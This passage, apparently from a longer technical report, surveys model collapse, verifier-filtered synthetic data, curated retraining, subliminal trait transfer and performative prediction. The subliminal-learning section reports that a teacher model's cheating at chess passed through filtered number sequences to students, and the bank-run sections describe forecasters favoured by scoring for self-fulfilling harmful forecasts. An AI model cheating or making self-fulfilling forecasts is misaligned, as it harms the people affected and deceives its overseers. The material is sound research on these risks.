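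In May 2026, King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced that a single outside data point prevents model collapse in all cases. In June, a French science site's *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026) reported that one genuine human example is enough to prevent collapse, even among a vast amount of artificial data.

The underlying paper, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), is more cautious. It studies exponential families, which are distributions that a few averages determine completely, as the proportion of heads does for coin tosses. In each round, the researchers draw samples from the current model and from an outside source, then fit a new model only to these samples. Without outside samples or a prior, the estimates drift until the model produces only a narrow range of results. One outside sample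 per round prevented this in a simple model of magnets and in a model of random counts, however many samples came from the current model. A prior alone did not prevent it for the random counts. According to the paper, how well either remedy works depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data.

A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be far from accurate. When M is large and there is no prior, the estimates are eventually distributed in proportion to e^(−2mD), where D measures how far the model is from the outside distribution. This is roughly the spread expected from 2m outside observations, so one outside sample per round gives the model about as much information as two observations would.

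For the headache reports, where the true rate is 15%, the formula gives estimates with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Almost a third of the time, the model's estimate would be below 1%. Reducing the standard deviation to 3 points takes about 70 human reports in every round. After a hundred rounds, that adds up to 7,000 reports, but the estimate is only as accurate as one from about 140 clean reports, because each round discards the reports from earlier rounds.

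Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, keep the old data. Their model is a bell curve in several dimensions. In each round, it trains on everything collected so far plus a new batch of real and generated samples, without knowing which are which. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when the sum

Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data)

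grows without limit. With equal batches, any constant real share satisfies this, and so does a share that shrinks as slowly as 1/log t, where t is the round. A share that shrinks like 1/√t does not.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. If real samples make up more than half of each batch, doubling the data roughly halves the squared error, as with clean data. If they make up 10%, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 1% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. By one calculation, a million samples with a tenth of them real are worth only about 100 clean ones, whereas removing the generated samples perfectly would leave 100,000 real ones.

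The error can also rise before it falls, by 25% when 10% of the data is real, so a rising reference score doesn't prove that a model is heading for collapse.

Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator on small pictures. Quality rose above its starting level with every nonzero share of real images they tried, but it rose more slowly when the share was low and eventually stopped improving when most of the images were generated. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) cover a wider range of statistical models. They prove that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but also that collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly without some of their assumptions.

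These positive results assume that the model samples faithfully from its own probabilities, but chatbots often run at a lower temperature. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) shows that the model then degenerates unless each round brings in enough outside data. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, describe the long-run behaviour with an equation for models that choose among a fixed list of outcomes. Leaving out training error, the model settles where

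τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) = 0.

Here θ₀ is the human distribution, θ is the model's, τ(θ) is what the model produces at the chosen temperature, and μ is the number of human records per machine record. If the true headache rate is 15% and the temperature is 0.7, the equation gives these results:

| Human share of new data | Rate the model settles on |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 9.4% |
| 90% | 14.2% |

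In every row, the model is stable but the training target is wrong. At a temperature of 1, where τ(θ) equals θ, the model would settle at 15% with any positive human share.

Marchi and colleagues also derive a human share that guarantees stability, and conclude that models need more human data than earlier work implied. At a temperature of 1, if the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, the guarantee requires over two million human records for each machine record. Their own equation converges to the right answer with far less, so the figure is better read as a sufficient amount than as the minimum.

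No theorem here gives a safe share of human text for a large language model. Le's experiment with OPT-125m, which discarded earlier text, is closer to the real case. In that experiment, a 10% share of fresh text reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. A developer could estimate the share it needs by training small models for several rounds with different amounts of human text and comparing them on the reference set.

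Paying people to write the anchor would cost far more than paying them to write the reference set. If a person writes 1,000 tokens an hour for $15, a 10% human share of a trillion new tokens would cost $1.5 billion. Stored human text can provide most of an anchor for much less, but the developer still needs people who are writing about recent events now.

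## Synthetic data admitted only after verification

A model can write new training text far more cheaply than people can. It seems a developer could use that text safely by verifying it first. In this loop, the model generates candidates, a verifier checks each one, the developer keeps those it accepts, and the next model trains on them.

### What the kept data look like

Let q(x) be the probability that the model writes x, and v(x) the probability that the verifier accepts it. As with text that passes a detector, the kept data follow the distribution

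q(x) × v(x) / Z,

where Z is the overall acceptance rate, the sum of q × v over all texts. A strictly proper score rewards the next model for matching this distribution, which is generally neither the posterior nor the distribution of human text. If v is the same for every text, the next model's target is the old model. To reproduce the human distribution p, the verifier would have to accept texts in proportion to p(x)/q(x), favouring whatever the model writes too rarely. A program that checks answers for correctness has no information about that ratio.

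A developer therefore has to ask whether the accepted statements are true, and also whether they are a fair sample.

Even a mediocre verifier can make synthetic data much more accurate. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 570 right and 40 wrong, so 93% of the kept data are correct. Each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by 9.5. If the next model is as accurate as the kept data and its answers go through the same verifier, 99% of the second round's data will be correct.

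Results on hard questions can be much worse than that average. Where the model is right only 1% of the time, the same verifier accepts about 10 right answers and 99 wrong ones out of 1,000, so only 9% of the kept answers are correct. If the verifier shares one of the model's misconceptions, it may accept the wrong answer as readily as the right one, and then further rounds don't help.

A verifier can favor one style over another even when every answer is correct. Suppose the model writes in two equally valid styles, and the verifier accepts 95% of answers in one and 80% in the other. Each round multiplies the ratio between them by about 1.19, so ten rounds multiply it by about 5.6. Styles that started out equally common end up at 85% and 15%.

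The same thing can happen to facts. Suppose the ferry is late on 20% of mornings, and each morning the chatbot drafts a post that says "late" with its usual 44% probability. A program compares each draft with a ship tracker and keeps only the true ones. In 1,000 mornings it keeps 88 posts that say "late" and 448 that say "on time". All 536 are true, but only 16% of them say "late". The developer can recover the correct rate by keeping the rejected drafts along with the verdicts, because a rejected "on time" shows that the ferry was late. Adding those 112 drafts brings the total to 200 late mornings in 1,000.

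### How independent the verifier is

Verification is more useful the less it depends on what the model has already learned. Proof checkers and executed code are the most independent verifiers because they follow fixed rules that the model's errors can't change. But a proof checker examines only the formal statement, so a model that mistranslates a question can prove something true but irrelevant. A test suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought to test, and it is much less independent if the model also wrote the tests.

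Physical measurements come next. A ship tracker makes errors, but they don't depend on what the chatbot wrote. Unlike a proof, a measurement also adds a new observation.

Human reviewers know many things that models don't, but they may have learned a claim from a chatbot or may ask one to check it. They also tend to approve of text that reads well. A separate model is usually a weaker check because it has probably learned from much of the same web text and may repeat the same error.

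The model itself is the weakest verifier, because its judgments depend only on its training data and chance. Like its other outputs, they add no evidence about the world.

### Why proofs help without adding observations

An ideal Bayesian reasoner wouldn't need a proof checker, because with unlimited computing power it would already know that 8,051 = 83 × 97. The equation has a probability of one under every theory about the ferry, so adding it to the dataset leaves the posterior unchanged.

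A neural network has limited computing power and may give a 30% probability to the claim that 8,051 is prime, even though the claim's posterior probability is zero. A verified multiplication reveals the error, and training on it moves the network closer to the posterior without changing the posterior itself. Multiplying two numbers is also much easier than finding the factors of their product, so a lucky guess at the factors can become a reliable record with little computation. Bengio and colleagues allow proofs and executed computations in factual syntax, so this record can enter the dataset as a fact rather than as a model's statement.

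The choice of examples still matters. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 conjectures, of which 300 are true, and finds valid proofs of 200. If the dataset contains only those 200, a learner that treats them as a random sample will conclude that nearly all such conjectures are true. To avoid this, the learner has to compute its posterior using the probability, under each theory, that a record would be produced and kept, not only the probability of the record's content.

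If a developer chooses the questions before seeing any answers and stores every result, the choice usually has the same probability under every theory, so it cancels out when comparing them. If the choice depends on the answers, the developer should also store the failures, such as a model searching for an hour without finding a proof of a conjecture. This record is only weak evidence against the conjecture, but it stops the successes from looking typical.

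Verified mathematics can also distort a model's estimate of what people write. If a developer adds a trillion tokens of unlabeled machine-written proofs to the training data, the next model will overestimate how often people write proofs. The developer can avoid this by using the proofs only to train the network to compute the posterior, as the Scientist AI design does with simulated examples.

### Experiments with imperfect verifiers

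Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested verification on a task with known answers. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true answer.

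The model could often produce a correct answer, but its own probabilities didn't reliably identify which one was correct. Its ordinary answers were correct 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was correct only 19.2% of the time.

The team then trained new models on up to 10 million generated answers. Without verification, a model trained on all 10 million, 50 times as many examples as the original model had seen, was still worse than the original. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The team also tried verifiers that accepted every correct answer and a fixed share of wrong ones. With 10 million accepted answers, the new model outperformed the original when the verifier accepted no more than about 54% of wrong answers.

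For a simpler task with two possible labels, they prove that there is a sharp threshold. If the verifier accepts a fraction ϕ of right labels and ψ of wrong ones, the threshold is

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/ϕ).

The threshold p* is the generator error rate at which the accepted data contain equal numbers of right and wrong labels. With unlimited data, the new model becomes always right if the generator's error rate is below p* and always wrong if it is above. For the verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, p* is about 0.90, so the new model could still become always right when the generator is wrong nearly 90% of the time.

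This theorem is about picking the right label, which isn't enough for a predictor that reports probabilities. If 93% of the accepted answers to a question are right, a model that picks the most common answer is always right. But a proper score still rewards the model for reporting 93%, even if the answer is mathematically certain.

Feng and colleagues also tested news summaries, where no program can settle which summary is correct. They trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. Training on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones gave a better model than training on the entire human-written set. But this verifier needs a human summary of every article, so it can't replace the human data.

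Among the more realistic verifiers, Llama-3 was no better than random choice at selecting summaries, although it writes better ones than Llama-2. Training on the summaries Llama-2 selected itself did improve on the original model. The team suggests that Llama-2 favoured easy examples, and that the articles it had not trained on added new information. Developers therefore can't assume that a stronger model is a better verifier, and should measure how often a verifier accepts right and wrong answers before using it.

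Verification can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study linear regression with a verifier that measures each answer's error exactly and accepts those within a chosen distance of the truth. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, tightening the limit first reduced the final error and then increased it. Fewer answers pass a strict test, and if the model's own errors are larger than the random variation in its answers, those that pass come mainly from inputs it already handles well. A moderate amount of extra randomness in the answers can help, because some of them then land closer to the truth than the model's best guess.

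### Convergence to the verifier's beliefs

If a developer repeats the loop many times, the verifier's errors become the main problem. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) examine this for linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their verifier has its own estimate of the unknown parameters, which they call its knowledge center, and accepts data points close enough to what that estimate predicts. Each new model trains only on the latest accepted data.

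One round can improve the model because the verifier rejects answers that random error has pushed far from the truth, but only if this gain outweighs the bias the verifier adds. Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades. Yi and colleagues prove that if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's knowledge center, whether or not that matches the truth. A stricter verifier mainly speeds up this convergence.

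Suppose the true headache rate is 15%, the model's first estimate is 17%, and the verifier's estimate is 12%. If each round moves the model's estimate a fifth of the way to the verifier's, it falls to 16% after one round and 15.2% after two, which is close to the true rate. After ten rounds it is 12.5%, which is further from the true rate than the first estimate was.

Yi and colleagues saw something similar with images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on generated images filtered by a verifier. The verifier was a program trained on 60,000 real and 60,000 generated images, and the team kept the top 10% of new images for each digit. The images degenerated without a verifier, but with one, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image realism where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained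 on all 60,000 real images.

But the team also measured a bound on the generator's logarithmic score, which is closer to what matters for a posterior. This bound improved less and could start getting worse after about ten rounds. The verifier favored realistic images and tended to reject unusual digits that were hard to generate, so the images could look real while easy digits became too common.

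Yi and colleagues retrained SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, for 15 rounds on the 12.5% of synthetic news summaries that best matched human ones. Its summaries improved steadily, but again the verifier had access to the human answers. The theory also assumes that the verifier never changes, so a developer who replaced it with the latest model every round would lose even the fixed point.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors grow exponentially over repeated training unless the developer adds enough real data or the model filters its own outputs. They show that a model that filters its outputs using its internal confidence scores, without an outside verifier, can avoid collapse even when all its training data are synthetic.

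This is a useful result about stability, but the filter can't correct an error that the model is confident about, and it can create new errors. For example, a simple filter, which may differ from the one in the theorem, could accept each output in proportion to the probability the model gave it. The headache model mentions a headache in 10.8% of its reports, but after one round of this filter, only 1.4% of the kept reports mention one. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues observed that models are unusually confident about their own text, so high confidence is often a sign of familiarity.

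### When curation becomes reward maximization

People already act as verifiers when they choose which outputs to publish. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and only enlarged pictures entered JourneyDB, a dataset that developers can use for training.

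In their model of this process, a curator sees K outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is a reward that measures how much the curator likes x. If K is very large, each round of retraining turns the model's distribution p_t into

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^r(x) / (the average of e^r under p_t).

After t rounds, curated retraining has multiplied the original probabilities by e^(t·r(x)) and rescaled them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to maximize a reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. Its best solution multiplies the original probabilities by e^(r(x)/β) and rescales them, so ten rounds of curated retraining are equivalent to RLHF with β = 0.1. As the rounds continue, the equivalent β shrinks towards zero, and the model produces only what the curators like most.

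Every model in the series trains on a fixed dataset with the logarithmic score, so the reward never appears in the training objective. It enters through the choice of data. Bayes' rule would also multiply by e^r if each round brought evidence with a log-likelihood of r, so the learner in effect treats the curators' preferences as evidence about the world.

For example, suppose travellers prefer to share good news, so they keep 95% of posts that predict an on-time ferry and 80% of those that predict a late one. After ten rounds, the model's chance of a late ferry falls from 44% to 12%, although nobody has learned anything about the ferry. If people keep answers because of their effects, the data also carry the kind of signal that consequence invariance is meant to exclude.

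Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 pictures and a program kept 2,500. When the program favoured pictures that a classifier recognized as airplanes, the model produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds. When it favoured pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class, some classes still grew at the expense of others, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

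Human data limit this drift without removing it. In the example of the two writing styles, if people use both equally often, the favoured style settles at about 54% when half of each round's data come from people, and at 77% when a tenth do. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on the drift, but it applies only if the synthetic share is small enough. When curators choose among four outputs, that share must be below a quarter. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data wasn't enough to offset curators who deliberately tried to misdirect the model.

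### Traits that pass through the filter

A verifier can remove only the differences it detects. If it accepts every sequence of three-digit numbers, v is constant across those sequences, and the kept data preserve all the model's habits in choosing numbers. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that such habits can pass unrelated traits to a model trained on the data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their study appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

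Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a procedure in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers train a "student" model on the rest, then ask it for its favourite animal. Students often answered "cat", although they had never seen the instruction or the word.

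The original team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. In theory, a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher tends to move towards the teacher when it imitates any of the teacher's outputs, which supports this condition.

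Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one test with the standard Qwen instructions, training raised the share of answers that mentioned a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they left out those instructions during testing, the share was 12.9%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between the Qwen and OLMo model families.

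More recent experiments contradict some of these limits. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the parameters, and between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. They compared each student with controls that had trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
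|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are increases in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. Transfer does occur between different models, but it is usually weak. Most of these models were very small, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students' general language ability declined.

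Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies. The random sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo. So part of the signal can be that the teacher writes some numbers slightly too often, which no check of the individual numbers would catch.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more serious than animal preferences between copies of the same model. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated requests and removed anything about counting or spelling, which left 11,000 answers. A student trained on these answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the team trained only certain layers of both models. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

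In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Students trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Some of the experiments, including this one, used the teacher's probabilities for each token as well as its text. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, such as a preference for a similar colour.

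These results matter most for a developer who starts each new model from the previous one's weights and trains it on the previous one's verified answers. Training from random weights, as Bengio and colleagues plan to do, should weaken the effect, but the newer experiments suggest that it may not eliminate it. A developer could also limit what the old model passes on by having an ordinary program choose the problems at random and storing only each problem and its checked result. This would probably remove most of the signal, but it would also remove the worked steps that make many proofs useful for training.

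### Scale, freshness and fields without a checker

In mathematics and programming, the supply of verified data is limited mainly by computing power. If a model is right 60% of the time, a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones keeps 61% of its answers, so each kept record takes about 1.6 attempts. If the model is right only once in a thousand attempts, a perfect verifier keeps one record per thousand. Hard problems therefore use much more computing power per record, and a developer with a fixed budget will be tempted to fill the dataset with easy ones that teach the next model little.

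Proofs stay valid, but they contain no information about recent events. Verification works well for a new software library, because a developer can run code against the latest version and store the results. For most other recent developments, the verifier itself needs recent information. Someone who can check the chatbot's posts against a ship tracker already has the arrival times, which are better training data than the posts. The synthetic text adds at most some variety in wording.

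Most of what people write about has no comparable checker. A program can test whether a citation exists, but it usually can't establish why a government fell or whether a witness was telling the truth. People can check some of these claims, but a billion checks would cost $250 million at $15 an hour and one claim a minute, and many claims would take far longer.

Using a model as the verifier is cheaper, but convergence to the verifier's beliefs is most dangerous in fields where nobody has a list of correct answers that would reveal it. In these fields, a developer can still use a model to find sources or point out contradictions, then add the sources themselves to the dataset. An accepted answer should enter the dataset only as a record that one model wrote it and another approved it, because the two models may share a mistake.

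## Influence that reaches the data through people and events

Even if a developer removes every machine-written sentence from the next training set, the old model may still have influenced what remains, because people read its answers, repeat them and act on them.

For example, a newspaper asks a model how likely a bank is to suffer a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them. The newspaper publishes the model's answer, 95%. Readers hurry to withdraw their savings, and the bank closes. Human journalists report the closure accurately, so their reports are good evidence that it happened.

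The reports can still mislead a learner about why the bank closed. Suppose half of all similar banks are unsound. Without an alarming forecast, an unsound bank has an 18% chance of a run and a sound one has a 2% chance, so a run raises the probability that the bank was unsound from 50% to 90%. After an alarming forecast, depositors rush to withdraw from either kind of bank, and the chance of a run is 95% for both. The run is then no evidence about soundness, so the probability should stay at 50%, unless the forecast used evidence the learner lacks. The developer should therefore record the published forecast along with the news of the run.

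These reports contain no machine text for logs, watermarks or detectors to identify. A snapshot from before the model's release excludes the model's influence, but it also excludes the run.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines performative predictions as those that influence the outcome they aim to predict. In one of its examples, a lender predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's notation, D(θ) is the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training assumes this distribution is the same for every θ.

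A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that deploying it produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. The stable and optimal models can differ.

A single published probability works in a similar way. Let f(p) be the chance of a run after the newspaper publishes a forecast of p. The forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p. Suppose that depositors stay calm if the forecast is below 50%, which leaves a 10% chance of a run, and panic if it is 50% or more, which makes the chance 95%. These are the results for four forecasts, with the expected logarithmic score measured after publication:

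| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 30% | 10% | −0.441 |
| 60% | 95% | −0.531 |
| 95% | 95% | −0.199 |

Only the 10% and 95% forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each is accurate once the newspaper has published it. The 95% forecast causes the run, but it has the better score.

Strict propriety doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees that an honest forecast scores best only when the chance of a run is fixed, and here the forecast changes that chance. Among self-consistent forecasts, the logarithmic score favours the one that makes the outcome more predictable, whether or not the outcome is harmful. If panic led to a run only 80% of the time, the self-consistent forecast of 80% would score −0.500, and the calm forecast would score higher.

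The best-scoring forecast may not be accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives the example of a bank run whose probability rises smoothly with the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning that each is accurate once people have reacted to it. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both score −0.325, but a forecast of about 97% scores higher, at −0.252, although it makes a run only 94% likely. The paper proves that every strictly proper score has this fault for some pattern of reactions. For events with two outcomes, special scores can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can do this.

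### Influence without a reward for influence

If a developer keeps whichever model scores best on events that happen after its forecasts, this selection rewards models for causing the events they forecast, as in the earlier example where a forecast of delays made a ferry late. Fitting the next model to events that have already happened gives no such reward.

The data can still carry the old model's influence. If the first model forecasts a 30% chance of a run for many similar banks, about 10% of them suffer runs, and its successor learns to forecast 10%. If the first model forecasts 60% instead, runs hit 95% of the banks, the successor learns to forecast 95%, and each later round of data confirms that forecast. The first model's forecast determines where later models settle, even though nothing in training favoured runs.

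Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is suitably curved and a small change in the model has a small effect on the data. The sudden panic at 50% violates the second condition. A 2023 survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction*, reports that retraining on data that includes earlier models' outputs also converges if the share of those outputs is small enough.

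A posterior based on the later records would be accurate for banks with published forecasts, but unreliable for other banks if the records omitted the forecasts.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

One reply is to score the model only when its forecast can't have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle. With a small probability, a device hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

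R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 if it didn't, and S is a proper score that compares the answer o with the outcome F. The oracle does best by reporting what would happen if nobody read its answer. For the bank, a hidden forecast of 10% scores −0.325 on average. A hidden forecast of 95% causes no panic and scores −2.70.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with a causal diagram. What happens after people read an answer has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

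The main objection is that hidden cases are scarce. If the device hides one forecast in a hundred, 10,000 forecasts provide only 100 scored cases, including about ten runs. The standard error of the estimated rate is 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if all 10,000 could be scored. Hiding more forecasts provides more data but makes the system less useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after the first answer is hidden, since the second answer could influence the outcome, but a developer can't stop a newspaper from asking a rival's model.

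An oracle whose predictions are accurate when hidden can still be wrong when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would otherwise have earned 6, the network learns to predict 6, but releasing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. A released prediction of 10.5 would have been correct, because the company would then have earned 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for released ones.

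The same problem can endanger a bank. If a weaker bank has a 55% chance of a run when nobody reads a forecast, the oracle reports 55%. If depositors react as before, publishing this forecast raises the chance to 95%, even though the oracle had no incentive to cause a run.

People sometimes want a forecast to prove wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that help them prevent the harm. For example, a regulator who privately learned of the 55% risk could lend the bank money. The paper also proposes hiding answers only inside the system's planning model. This removes the need to actually hide answers in some cases, but the answers are then only as good as the model's account of a world without the forecast.

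### Treating a published forecast as an intervention

Bengio and colleagues have their Predictor model the effects of publication. It must answer questions such as "what is the chance of a bank run if the system publishes q?" for different values of q. They treat publication as an intervention, for the same reason that a model shouldn't treat its own words as evidence. If the Predictor merely learned that someone had published a forecast of 95%, it might infer that the bank was already in trouble. Treating publication as an intervention rules out this inference, because an intervention can change the probabilities of later events but not of earlier ones.

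A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a forecast that satisfies

q = Q(run | do(publish q)),

where do marks the intervention. In the first bank example, both 10% and 95% satisfy the equation. The scaffold chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safer forecast, and it can also withhold the answer. The choice that a training score would have made in favour of the run is now a written rule.

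If the reaction to forecasts is continuous, at least one self-consistent forecast always exists, but if the reaction jumps, there may be none. Suppose a central bank rescues a troubled bank whenever the forecast chance of a run is 50% or more, and otherwise does nothing. The chance of a run is 5% with a rescue and 60% without one. When no self-consistent forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold pick the forecast with approximately the smallest error. Among whole percentages, that is 49%, which is 11 points too low and leaves the bank without help. A forecast of 60% would be 55 points too high but would probably save the bank. Whoever sets the rules for releasing forecasts therefore has to weigh accuracy against harm, and people may reasonably disagree about the balance.

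The more basic difficulty is getting the Predictor's answers about publication right. Fornasiere and colleagues, who propose the same kind of question, say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately "remains an open problem". Historical records show what happened after people published forecasts, but alarming forecasts mostly concern banks already in trouble. If 95 of 100 such banks suffered runs, we can't tell from the records alone how many would have suffered them without the forecasts. Publishing forecasts at random would settle this, but nobody should publish a random forecast that a bank will fail. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations where predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. This is sensible, but depositors may react differently when their own savings are at stake.

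In simple cases, a developer can estimate a model's influence from its retraining history. Hardt shows how, assuming that the outcome is a fixed signal plus a constant multiple of the prediction. Suppose depositors withdraw 4% of their money plus half of the share the model predicts. A first model that predicts 4% leads to withdrawals of 6%, and a second that predicts 6% leads to 7%. The predictions of 4%, 6% and 7% rise by 2 points and then by 1, so the multiple is one half. Subtracting half of 4 from 6 recovers the original 4%. The method fails if the bank's condition also changes between rounds, or if panic starts at a threshold, because the multiple is then not constant.

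### Fixed datasets and choices between rounds

The Scientist AI papers also describe keeping each run's dataset fixed. If a Predictor's forecast causes a bank to close, news of the closure can enter only a later run's dataset, so it can't reward that Predictor.

But selection can return between training runs. Suppose a company sells two Predictors that cover similar banks. Both usually publish self-consistent forecasts, but one tends towards 10% and the other towards 95%. The alarming Predictor has the better average score, which the company takes for better judgement. If the company bases its next product on that Predictor's design, it has selected a Predictor for the consequences of its forecasts, even though every training run used a fixed dataset and a proper score.

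The strongest objection to relying on fixed datasets alone is that customers, investors and managers naturally prefer forecasters with good records. The ban on choosing among saved versions of a model by their errors after deployment is harder to apply to these people. Over many rounds, their choices could have the same effect as a training reward, even if nobody intended it.

Hidden forecasts could help a developer compare designs on events that none of the designs influenced. A hundred hidden cases are too few to train a model, but they may be enough to expose a design that forecasts 95% for events that happen 10% of the time when no forecast is published. The developer would also have to ignore sales figures and public track records when choosing a design, which is difficult for a company that needs customers.

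### Measured effects on writing and speech

People can also carry a model's claims into the data by repeating them in their own words. The best measurements of AI influence track words rather than claims, because words are easier to trace.

Written text is poor evidence of changes in people's own habits, because models now help write much of it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, estimated that by late 2024, models had helped write about 18% of consumers' financial complaints and 24% of corporate press releases. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) examined over 37,000 papers on language processing from before and after ChatGPT's release. The changes between the two periods broadly matched those a model made when editing 3,000 human-written passages, which suggests that many of them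 come from using the tools.

A much broader study of news has the same problem. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) identified words that GPT-4.1-mini overused when it completed news sentences. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%. The pattern is consistent with AI influence, but it can't show whether journalists had adopted the words themselves or pasted in AI-generated text.

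Unscripted speech mostly avoids this problem. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words of conversational podcasts from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, although only five of the increases were statistically significant. Overall, use of the 20 words rose by about 23%, compared with 3% for their synonyms. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

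Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, provide stronger evidence of causation. They analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, including episodes up to April 2026, and used software to exclude scripted speech. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words that had followed the same frequency trend before ChatGPT's release. "Delve" rose to about 44% above its control in science and technology podcasts between 13 and 18 months after the release. The team found no comparable rise in such words when they applied the analysis to earlier periods.

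The influence didn't always last. By the final six months of the data, "delve" had fallen to 15% below its control in those podcasts, while "boast" and "meticulous" remained more common. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as an AI word, and newer models also use it less.

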